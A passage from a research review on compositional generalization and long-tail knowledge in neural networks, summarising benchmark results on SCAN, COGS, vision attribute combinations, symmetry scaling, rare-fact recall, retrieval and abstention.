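Categories also mattered for longer commands. Training included "around right twice" but not "around right thrice". Without categories, the system sometimes processed "right thrice" first, which turned "jump around right thrice" into 16 actions instead of 24. It could make this mistake and still score perfectly on the training data. Three of five runs without categories scored about 20% on the length test, while all five runs with categories scored 100%. The design choices that made new combinations work therefore included much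 more than a stack. Another team's network, which had a learned stack but no symbolic machine, scored 17% on the length test and 0% on the "jump" test.

Chen and colleagues also had to stop the network from bypassing the rules. The machine allows the network to read an entire command and replace it with the entire answer in one step, as an ordinary network does. During training they therefore limited each replacement to two actions and started with the shortest commands. These choices are sensible for SCAN, but people made them knowing which combinations the test would hold out, and designers of a driving system have no such list of the combinations they will later face. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already warned that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

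### What the rules cost on natural wording

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) tests a different structured system on natural wording, which Chen and colleagues did not do with their parser. The system learns a grammar from examples. It starts with one rule for each training example and looks for more general rules that make the whole grammar shorter while still generating every example. From SCAN, for instance, it learns that "thrice" means writing the preceding action sequence three times. The paper compares this grammar with T5, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text, and with a hybrid that uses the grammar's answer when there is one and T5's answer otherwise.

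Two of the datasets contain questions written by people. GeoQuery is about US geography, and Spider requires queries to many different databases. The "divergent" rows in this table use splits that separate training and test combinations, much as CFQ does.

| Test | T5 | Grammar alone | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 14.4% | 100% | 100% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary | 92.9% | 76.8% | 92.9% |
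| GeoQuery, longer queries | 39.1% | 37.4% | 52.2% |
| GeoQuery, divergent | 54.3% | 41.1% | 56.6% |
| Spider, ordinary | 82.0% | 1.3% | 81.8% |
| Spider, divergent | 60.9% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The grammar alone was perfect on SCAN, worse than T5 on every version of GeoQuery, and almost useless on Spider. People phrase the same question in many ways, and the grammar can only handle wording that matches its rules exactly. Spider's query language added to the difficulty because one phrase in a question often corresponds to several separated pieces of the query. Two networks designed for SCAN also scored only 62% and 78% on ordinary GeoQuery questions.

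The hybrid is the more interesting case for safety. Compared with T5, it gained nothing on ordinary GeoQuery questions and 13.1 percentage points on longer queries, so its extra gain on unfamiliar cases was 13.1 points. The extra gain was only 2.3 points on the divergent split, and there was none on Spider. Adding a grammar to a learned model therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy, but it helped mainly on longer queries.

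When the grammar failed, it usually gave no answer rather than a wrong one. On ordinary GeoQuery questions it answered 80% of the time, and 96% of those answers were correct. On the divergent split it answered only 44% of the time, but 94% of those answers were still correct. Shaw and colleagues counted a missing answer as an error, as is usual in benchmarks, but in a system with a safe fallback, such as handing over to a person, a missing answer is much better than a confident wrong one.

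### Better scores without a special parser

Part of the early collapse resulted from how researchers had trained their networks. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, reexamined a common practice called early stopping, in which training ends once accuracy on ordinary validation data stops improving. Almost any reasonable network soon reaches nearly 100% on ordinary COGS sentences, so training stopped while the network was still improving on new combinations. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, the transformer's score rose from 35% to 65%. With other changes to the settings, it reached 81%.

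Versions of the transformer that differed only in how they scaled their internal codes for words and positions all scored 100% on familiar COGS combinations, but their averages on new combinations ranged from 62% to 80%. Csordás and colleagues could find this difference only by looking at the held-out test of new combinations. They recommend that future benchmarks provide a separate set of unfamiliar cases for development, so that designers don't tune their systems to the final test.

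Changing the settings wasn't enough on SCAN's length test, where the ordinary transformer scored zero. Encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions raised this to 20%. A transformer that also reused the same weights in every layer scored 100% when training included sequences of up to 26 actions instead of 22. With the original limit of 22, about 80% of the test commands include combinations of rules that never occur in training. Distance-based positions and shared weights are themselves built-in structure, though much more general than a grammar.

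*ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical formulas COGS uses as answers that strongly influence scores, and argues that they undermine the test as a measure of whether a model can work out meanings. Some apparent failures to combine meanings were therefore due to notation. The difference between new vocabulary and new structures still matters, though. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the vocabulary cases in COGS amount to filling fixed templates, so a high average can hide continued failure on new structures.

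Making models larger did not reliably help them handle new combinations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested models with 60 million to 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. When they fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on examples from the task, accuracy on new combinations mostly stayed flat or fell as the models grew, except on CFQ. When they instead put a few examples in the prompt without further training, larger models did better, but even the largest usually did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones.

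The errors suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a model's tendency to repeat patterns that are common in its training data. One request was to schedule a "Tuesday morning meeting with my team". The smallest model correctly invited the team. A version with 11 billion parameters called the event "Team Meeting" and invited nobody, probably because most of its training requests had involved calendars alone. Qiu and colleagues found that in 72% of the larger model's errors on one GeoQuery split, it had replaced the correct three-symbol sequence with one that was more frequent in the training data. For the question of which river flows through a place, the wrong sequence had occurred 51 times in training and the correct one 4 times.

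Breaking the problem into steps worked much better. In "least-to-most" prompting, the language model first splits a command into simpler ones in response to one prompt. It then translates these in order, using a new prompt for each that includes the earlier answers. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model translates "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", and then "walk twice". *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method had already reached 99.7% on SCAN with only 14 translation examples.

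Drozdov and colleagues extended the method to COGS and CFQ, where splitting a sentence requires grammatical analysis. The model identifies the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases through a series of prompts, and a hand-written procedure chooses examples that cover as many of those pieces as possible. The method scored 99.2% on COGS and 95% on CFQ, with the CFQ examples drawn from about 1% of the training set. The best specialized architecture for CFQ had scored below 91% with the full training set. By 2022, general-purpose models could nearly match or beat specialized parsers on all three tests, and the tests had little room left to distinguish better models.

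These results weaken the case for special architectures more than the case for built-in structure, because the structure was in the procedure around the model rather than in its architecture. Drozdov and colleagues specified the stages of grammatical analysis, and for COGS they selected the pool of 89 examples by hand to include the verbs needed for the test.

A large model's success is also harder to interpret than a small network's. SCAN's commands and answers have been public for years, so a large model's web training data may include them. Even if it doesn't, it certainly includes many sentences with "jump", so combinations with that word are no longer new in the sense that Lake and Baroni intended. T5 scored 99.5% on the "jump" test but 62% on "turn left" and 14% on longer sequences. This is probably because its earlier training had shown it that "jump" behaves like "walk" but had taught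 it much less about SCAN's other rules.

### Can training take the place of symbols?

Griffiths and colleagues use results like these to argue more broadly that training can provide inductive biases that researchers used to think required symbols. A network trained on many related problems has different biases from the same network with random starting weights, so the failures of small networks trained from scratch are weak evidence about large pre-trained ones. Griffiths and colleagues agree that new architectures alone didn't solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem, and that a network trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalize systematically.

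Their main example is meta-learning, in which a network trains on a family of problems so that it can learn the next one quickly. Lake had applied the idea to SCAN in 2019 by changing which action each verb stood for, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one exercise and RUN in the next. The network therefore had to learn what "jump" meant from the examples supplied with each exercise instead of memorizing one meaning. According to figures that Chen and colleagues collected, this raised accuracy on the "jump" test to 99.95%. Accuracy on longer sequences was still only 16.6%, since swapping the meanings of verbs provides no practice with length.

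In 2023, Lake and Baroni followed up with the small network whose systematicity Goodale and Mascarenhas disputed. They trained it on many different miniature grammars, and Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained this way match the varied mistakes of human subjects better than purely symbolic models do. This is important for a theory of the mind but less reassuring for safety, because a model of human performance can be expected to reproduce human errors too.

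In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) provide evidence that meta-learning can create something like symbolic structure inside a network. They used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a network could quickly learn any sequence of two alternating numbers. From these weights, they trained separate copies on the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6) and (2, 5). Adding the weights of the first two copies and subtracting those of the third produced a working network for (1, 6), a pair no copy had trained on. The same arithmetic worked much less reliably for networks with ordinary pre-training.

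Goodale and Mascarenhas's retest is still the strongest reply to Griffiths and colleagues, because it found unsystematic failures in the network that was supposed to show what meta-learning can do. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) offers further evidence about ordinary training. Cacioli trained small transformers on sentences about invented objects in which every noun went with a fixed shape, while color and texture varied. A learner could conclude from these sentences that shape defines a kind of object, as young children do. The models always recognized the right shape for nouns they had seen, but for new nouns they chose correctly only 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

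This result is weaker than it looks. As Cacioli describes the main test, the model has to choose between two shapes for a noun that never appeared in training. Unless the question also includes an example of the new object, any learner could only guess. In a more informative test, he used a group of objects whose fixed feature was texture. The models were right 98% to 100% of the time with the usual sentence pattern, but only 14% to 24% of the time with just the noun. They seem to have learned which kind of word fits each sentence pattern, without a general idea of what defines an object. These models had no meta-learning, so Griffiths and colleagues could accept this result without giving up their position.

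They also acknowledge that large models still have gaps. Misspellings, unusual capitalization or a change of tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, so its behavior is not reliably systematic. Models also need trillions of words of training text, whereas people learn a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less capable. Learning a bias through practice therefore also has a drawback, because someone has to supply enough related problems.

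## Controlled experiments that vary architecture, scale and data coverage

A large model may pass SCAN because of its architecture, its size or something in its training text. To separate these causes, researchers train networks on artificial data and change one factor at a time.

### Plain networks that learn to combine

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether a network without modules of its own can learn tasks that consist of modules. Each module was a set of random weights. To make a task, they picked up to K of M modules, gave each a strength between 0.5 and 1, and added them up:

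output = Ω × ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + … + z_MΘ_Mx),

where x is the input, Θₖ the weights of module k, zₖ its strength (zero if the task leaves it out), and Ω a fixed set of weights that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network under test received x and a description of the task, and had to produce the output. Choosing 3 of 16 modules gives 560 combinations, and choosing 6 of 32 gives 906,192, even before counting the different strengths.

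The networks were plain stacks of fully connected layers, with nothing in their design to keep the modules apart. They still succeeded on held-out combinations once training included enough different tasks. The number of tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so training had to cover a smaller share of a larger family. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they can memorize more. The form of the task description mattered little. With 16 modules and up to 3 per task, R² on held-out combinations was 1.00 when the network received the list of strengths or a verbal instruction, and 0.97 when it received only examples of the task.

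Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a plain network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error ε using on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons. The required size therefore grows only linearly with the number of modules. Going from 16 to 32 modules, for example, raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, but adds only about 16 units to the M in the formula. Memorizing each combination separately soon becomes far more expensive than learning the modules. Since training tends to favor simple solutions, this may explain why the networks found the general one. The theorem proves only that such a network exists, however, and leaves open whether training will find it.

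Success also depended on which tasks were in the training data. The networks failed on tasks that used a module left out of training. They also failed without connected support, and Redhardt and colleagues proved that no learner is guaranteed to succeed in that case.

Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare caused a noticeable drop in performance. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorize the few tasks in which a rare module occurs, without learning what the module does elsewhere. Their positive result therefore applies to new combinations of modules the network has seen often. This is encouraging for rare situations made up of familiar elements, such as a cyclist riding against the traffic through road works at night, but much less so for situations where an element is itself rare, such as a penny-farthing.

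A linear readout could recover a task's modules from the internal activity of the networks that succeeded. This partly held for four image generators that Redhardt and colleagues tested on requests such as a panda with melons for eyes. How well the readout identified the parts of a request explained 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of request. A check like this might one day warn of combinations a model can't handle, though someone would first have to list the parts.

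### More pictures or more combinations

More data can mean more examples of familiar combinations of attributes or examples of new ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the two separately. Their pictures had two labeled attributes, such as shape and color, with n possible values each. Every value appeared in training with only k values of the other attribute, and the networks had to recognize both attributes in the remaining combinations.

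A standard convolutional network trained with three values per attribute and two combinations for each was almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, its accuracy at recognizing colored handwritten digits fell by around 78%. Accuracy fell much less for other attributes, and by only 3% for orientation in one dataset.

In another experiment, which used only one training combination per value, Uselis and colleagues gave the network four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. If every red object is a square and every square is red, more pictures can't show whether a label refers to the color or the shape. Theory predicts this failure for disconnected data, so the result doesn't reveal much about the network.

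Accuracy on combinations left out of training rose with training diversity. When training included less than 10% of the combinations, the networks did no better than chance on the rest. With 25% to 75%, they scored 60% to 80%, and with more than 75% they passed 90% on most datasets. They needed a much larger share of the combinations than Redhardt and colleagues' networks did. One likely reason is that those networks received a description of each task's modules, whereas a vision network has to infer the attributes from pixels.

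The networks that did best on new combinations also had a simpler internal structure. Their code for a red square was close to the sum of a code for "red" and a code for "square". Uselis and colleagues proved that if the codes add up exactly and are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to recognize all the others. For two attributes with ten values each, that means 20 of the 100 combinations.

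Large pretrained vision models have this structure only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. On every dataset, the best model recognized at least one attribute more than 90% of the time in new combinations, but no model was perfect. CLIP was best with color and DINOv2 with shape. All the pretrained models did better than a network trained from scratch, and they improved further when the classifier on top of them was trained on more combinations. The web data used to train such models also have large gaps. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, most pairings of a noun and an adjective never occur, and plausible ones like "melted apple" are rare or missing.

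### Where architecture made a large difference

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of vision architectures, with more than 5,000 trained models and six datasets. It measures how new a combination of attributes is by counting how many of them a test picture shares with the most similar training picture. For example, if the attributes are shape, size and color, a small blue cube might share two of them with the most similar training picture, or only one.

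Accuracy mostly fell as test pictures shared fewer attributes with training pictures. On some datasets, most models were almost perfect when test pictures shared at least two attributes with a training picture, but struggled when some shared only one. A developer who tested only the easier new combinations could therefore get a misleadingly good result. No model succeeded on any dataset at extrapolation, where test pictures had attribute values that never occurred in training.

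Networks with a separate subnetwork for each attribute beat the best ordinary design by 21% on average, but had several times as many parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which have a separate first layer for each attribute and share the remaining layers. During training, mistakes about color don't change the first layer for shape. This table compares three versions of the same convolutional network on new combinations in four of the datasets.

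| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate subnetworks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Extra parameters | none | 6–16% | 300–600% |

Across all six datasets, Attribute Invariant Networks gained 23 percentage points on average. Almost all of this gain was on unfamiliar combinations, since nearly every model was already perfect on familiar ones. Training ordinary networks up to 240 times longer didn't produce similar results. Still, Attribute Invariant Networks got from a third to more than half of the new combinations in the table wrong, and they require a complete list of the relevant attributes, with a label for each one in every training picture.

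*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference. Most vision models consist of an encoder, which turns an image into an internal description. A decoder turns a description into an image, so a system that has one can interpret an image by searching for the description that would reproduce it.

Brady and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with one or two animals in front of a background. The networks might see penguins only in snow during training and then have to recognize a penguin in a desert. An answer counted as correct only if the network identified every animal and the background.

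| Model | Familiar pairs | New animal–background pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constrained decoder | 99.9% | 83.4% |
| Flexible decoder | 99.8% | 78.5% |
| Encoder only, slot attention | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| Encoder only, transformer | 100.0% | 0.008% |

The theoretical explanation is that the right constraint is much simpler for a decoder than for an encoder. A picture is roughly the sum of its parts' contributions, plus some limited interactions between them. Designers can build this constraint into a decoder, for instance by penalizing it when a pixel depends on more than one part, and the constraint also applies to combinations the decoder has never seen. The matching constraint for an encoder depends on the geometry of the whole set of possible images, including unseen ones, so designers can't specify it in advance.

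The decoder models in the table also had extra training. Brady and colleagues had the decoder generate pictures that combined the parts it had learned in new ways, then trained the encoder on those pictures. This method, called replay, supplied examples of the missing combinations. Structure worked here by improving coverage, so the comparison with encoder-only models is less direct than it appears in the table.

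Loosening the decoder's constraints lowered the score by only about 5 points. The flexible version had no penalty on mixing parts, and its image patches could exchange information freely, but it still stored each animal and the background in a separate slot. In another test, searching for the best description of each new picture helped a convolutional decoder without slots much less than it helped the structured decoder. Separate slots therefore seem to have mattered more than strict control over how the parts interact.

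Encoder-only models don't always fail this badly. They scored 53% to 65% on new pairings of animals and textures, and 96% to almost 100% on new pairs of animals. The animals never overlapped in the pictures, so the network could recognize each one without separating it from the other. Encoders pretrained on very large image collections also did well on the background test, though some of those collections may well contain similar combinations.

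Adding a decoder also raised the time for a training step from about 55 to 366 milliseconds. Searching for the best description took 750 steps of about 215 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images, or about five seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. Replay avoids this delay because it takes place during training.

### When the constraint doesn't fit the task

In all these successful designs, the researchers knew how the data were made. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Small transformers that learn arithmetic often memorize their training examples first and generalize only much later, a pattern known as grokking. Yildirim tried to remove the delay by fixing the length of the network's internal vectors, so that only their direction could carry information.

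One task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, with 30% of all pairs of numbers as training data. Ordinary networks needed about 54,000 passes through the data to generalize, and constrained ones needed about 2,400. Part of this gap came from the low learning rate. At a higher rate, ordinary networks needed 7,800 passes and the best constrained version without extra help needed 820. The constraint suits the task because networks usually solve it by placing the numbers around a circle, where only direction matters.

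Yildirim then tried the same constraint on the permutation group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network had to compute the result of doing one rearrangement after another, which depends on their order. Ordinary networks generalized in 8 of 10 runs. The constrained networks learned the training examples perfectly but generalized in none of their 10 runs, with test accuracy near chance after 100,000 passes. The constraint was wrong for the task, but this couldn't be seen from training accuracy. Yildirim doesn't claim that the constraint makes S5 impossible to learn, and other settings or longer training might have helped.

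Language has a milder version of the same problem. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the activation function, a curve that a network applies to its internal signals. The researchers tuned two such curves on one kind of text, using 64 numbers for each, then froze them and trained new models with them. The study covered more than 6,000 models with 40 to 120 million parameters and seven datasets of language, code and mathematics.

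Curves tuned for a dataset improved results on that dataset in all seven cases. Curves tuned on ordinary language also worked well for code, and they did about as well as the standard curves on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, and most didn't transfer well to other types of math question. When Teney and colleagues tuned the curves on scrambled text, the results were very poor, so the useful curves had captured more than word frequency.

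Tuned curves helped more on narrower tasks, raising accuracy by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on a single type of math question, compared with 1.3% for a model trained on all types. Designers can therefore gain more from specialized structure when they know exactly what a component will have to do than when they are building a general-purpose model. But these curves were learned from data, so they are evidence about inductive bias in general more than about hand-built structure. The models were also tested on the same kind of text or questions they had trained on, so the experiments did not test whether the curves help more in rare cases.

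### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

In the colliding-objects experiments of Brehmer and colleagues, the transformer with built-in symmetry had about half the error of the ordinary one at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The advantage did not clearly grow or shrink over this range, although many people expect built-in structure to help small models and become unnecessary as models and datasets grow. Symmetry is a good test of that expectation because in physics the right symmetry is often known exactly.

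These budgets count theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time. On the fitted curves, ten times more computation lowers the ordinary model's error by a factor of about 1.9. If the symmetric model ran ten times slower, its twofold lead would almost disappear. The largest budget was about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models at the time.

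Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, using up to 34 million training examples. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. For each design, they fitted the curve

error = F / C^γ,

where C is the amount of computation, F a constant and γ the rate at which more computation reduces the error.

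| Design | γ | Error left after ten times more computation |
|---|---:|---:|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| Symmetry, with simple vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| Symmetry, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| Symmetry, with higher-order geometry | 0.403 | 40% |

The designs ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time, which answers part of the objection to counting operations. They also penalized an ordinary network for violating the symmetry. This made training take about six times as much compute and left γ unchanged. Data augmentation prevented overfitting when they reused a small dataset many times, but it didn't improve γ either.

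Symmetry may not be the only cause, though. The four designs also differ in how many atoms they model jointly and how they represent geometry. γ varies widely among the three symmetric designs, so something besides symmetry must matter. Each model also had to fit on a single graphics processor.

Other results favor less constrained models. Brehmer and colleagues mention prominent models of protein folding and molecular shape whose developers saw no benefit from built-in symmetry and used data augmentation instead. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites atomic simulators without built-in symmetry that match or beat symmetric ones on benchmarks, though they may take longer to train.

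Loosening a symmetry can help even when it is correct, perhaps because strict constraints make a network harder to train. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) reports that in 3D shape recognition, networks that could break the symmetry during training beat the strict version at every dataset size. With only a quarter of the data, where strict symmetry should help most, the better of two relaxed versions scored 55.1% and the strict one 48.6%. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) describes a method that learns how much to relax the symmetry in each layer, up to a limit that depends on how far the data depart from it. Given such mixed evidence, the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) calls for more direct comparisons between built-in symmetry and data augmentation.

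Nearly all of these studies measure error on new examples from the same source as the training data, so they can't show whether symmetry helps more with rare cases. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) addresses a more relevant case, where training covers only a narrow range of orientations. When augmentation covered every orientation, an ordinary network caught up with the symmetric one on the task. With a narrow range, only an exactly symmetric network is guaranteed to treat unseen orientations like familiar ones, though plain transformers can sometimes learn to generalise beyond the rotations they were trained on.

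### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in data coverage. The plain networks of Redhardt and colleagues succeeded after training on tasks from across the whole range, whereas the vision experiments often remove whole blocks of combinations, so more depends on the architecture. Replay uses built-in structure to increase coverage, so structure and coverage are not simple alternatives.

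The training task also matters. A classifier can use any cue that predicts the right label in training, such as a snowy background for a penguin. A network trained to reproduce the whole image must account for both the animal and the background. In experiments by Brady and colleagues, however, an encoder trained with a decoder to reproduce images scored only 7.9% on new animal–background pairs until they added replay or search. The improvement came mostly from using the decoder on the new combinations.

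Model size and pretraining are harder to separate. Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, while Uselis and colleagues and Brady and colleagues found the opposite. Dataset size may explain part of the difference. The networks that did worse were pretrained on ImageNet, which is small compared with web-scale collections, and Brady and colleagues saw larger gains from larger collections. But the pretrained encoders that Brady and colleagues compared also differed in design and training method, so their results can't isolate the effect of scale. Fine-tuning may also matter, because Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained networks and Uselis and colleagues did not. It may have damaged what the networks had learned in pretraining, much as it strengthened common but wrong patterns in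 the language experiments.

Most of the models in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards, and most of the tasks are synthetic, with parts the researchers fully know. The experiments also usually give the network many examples of each part, so they provide little evidence about cases where a part is itself rare.

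## Long-tail studies of rare facts and rare classes

Two lines of research study parts that are themselves rare. One measures how well language models recall obscure facts, and the other measures how well image classifiers recognize classes with only a few training images.

### How often a fact must appear in training

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information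 to answer the question.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had mostly failed on those before the deletion.

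Accuracy on rare facts (those with fewer than 100 relevant documents) improved slowly with scale, rising linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy (the paper's introduction says 10¹⁵). Neither figure deserves much weight, because both are extrapolated from one family of 2022 models. Collecting more text of the same kind wouldn't help much, since facts that were rare in one of five large text collections were usually rare in the other four.

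*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) repeated the exercise with much newer models and 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest questions are about the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Even the strongest models scored about 22% to 28% on the most obscure level, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

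Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models clearly do better on reasoning tests. Scores on obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval includes gains of up to about 4 points a year, but not the 15 expected from the trend in reasoning.

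Li's explanation is that arbitrary facts, unlike reasoning methods, can't be compressed. Picking the right founding year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, however capable the network is, and earlier experiments suggest that a network stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Many large models now consist of subnetworks called experts, only a few of which run for each piece of text. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number in use did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This architecture reduces the computation needed to run a large model, but storing many facts still takes many parameters.

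Li's scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so cautious models can appear to know less than they do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, compared with 73.5% for the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mostly to more frequent refusals.

### Gaps that different models share

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model from one company might know facts that another company's model lacks. They used 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each phrased as a question in both Arabic and English. They asked five open models every question eight times and labeled a fact unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the 10% of facts with the most-viewed subjects, at least 58% were unknown to every model.

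To compare two models, Aijaz and colleagues divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. The overlap in the facts those models knew was 0.16 to 0.61.

Much of this contrast would arise by chance. If two unrelated models each lacked a random 80% of the facts, both would lack 64% and at least one would lack 96%, giving an overlap of 0.67 (64% divided by 96%). The measured overlap in ignorance was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap in knowledge was 5 to 12 times chance. Relative to chance, then, the models shared knowledge more than ignorance, despite the paper's title. The absolute figures matter more, though, for anyone planning to use a second model as a backup. A fact unknown to one model was also unknown to another in 76% to 99% of cases.

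Longer reasoning rarely supplied missing facts. Aijaz and colleagues compared levels of reasoning effort in gpt-oss-120B. In Arabic, high effort used about 20 times as much text as low effort and raised the share of known facts from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, the share rose by 2 points at medium effort and fell slightly at high effort. The model also wrote about twice as much before answering questions about unknown facts as about known ones, and its answers about unknown facts were nearly always wrong. Li found a similarly small effect. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning added 2.3 points on average and helped in only 18 pairs.

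These facts come from one cultural domain. Aijaz and colleagues also tested only open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and leading models would probably know more of the facts. The automatic grading missed some correct answers, so the shares of facts counted as unknown are somewhat too high.

### Looking facts up

Retrieval gives a model a search component that finds relevant passages in an outside source and adds them to the prompt. It is a structural change because designers move part of the system's knowledge from the trained weights to that source, which people can read and correct.

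When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the drop in accuracy on rare facts disappeared, and the models, like people, were most accurate on those facts. When an ordinary search engine chose three paragraphs instead, accuracy improved at every frequency level and most of all on rare facts, so the extra gain from retrieval was positive.

However, the search component can also do worse on rare subjects. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on questions about more and less popular subjects.

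The table shows how often the ten best passages included the answer on PopQA, a set of questions built from a public database of facts.

| Search method | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---:|---:|
| BM25, word matching | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever, learned | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed, larger and learned | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever with extra training on rare subjects | 74.5% | 81.3% |

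BM25 is a symbolic component, a fixed formula that counts the words a question shares with a passage and gives unusual words more weight. It can match a name without having seen that name in training examples, which helps explain why it beat the unmodified learned methods on rare subjects. It did much worse than those methods on frequent subjects.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Contriever on about 22,000 artificial questions about rare subjects. Its accuracy rose by 22.2 points on rare subjects and 1.3 points on frequent ones, a difference of 20.9 points. On a second dataset the difference was only 6.3 points. Most of the improvement on rare PopQA subjects came from training on rare subjects, since randomly chosen questions gave 14.5 of the 22.2 points. The trained system still performed poorly on unusually spelled names, and sending some questions to BM25 improved results by another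 4.6%. Targeted data therefore helped more than BM25's hand-written formula, but the formula was still useful where training helped least.

### Declining to answer

A system that can't find a fact can still avoid making one up. Aijaz and colleagues simulated this with Gemma-4-12B, one of their five models. When the model answered every Arabic question directly, it got 8.5% right and was confidently wrong on 90.3%. With a gate that let through only the questions it seemed likely to get right, it answered 6.9% of all questions correctly and 1.6% incorrectly, and left nearly all the rest unanswered. Sending the blocked questions to an idealized search raised the correct share to 87.3%.

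These figures are upper limits, because the simulated gate let a question through only if a trial answer had been correct, and a deployed system has no answer key. A more practical method used a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just before they answered. It ranked a known fact above an unknown one 89% to 95% of the time, though Aijaz and colleagues tested it only on clear-cut cases.

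The models did not reliably hedge on their own when they lacked a fact. Llama-3.1 hedged on 51.5% of the facts it lacked in Arabic but only 5% in English, so a developer who tested it in one language would have learned little about its hedging in the other.

Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering, defines a "hallucination rate":

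wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

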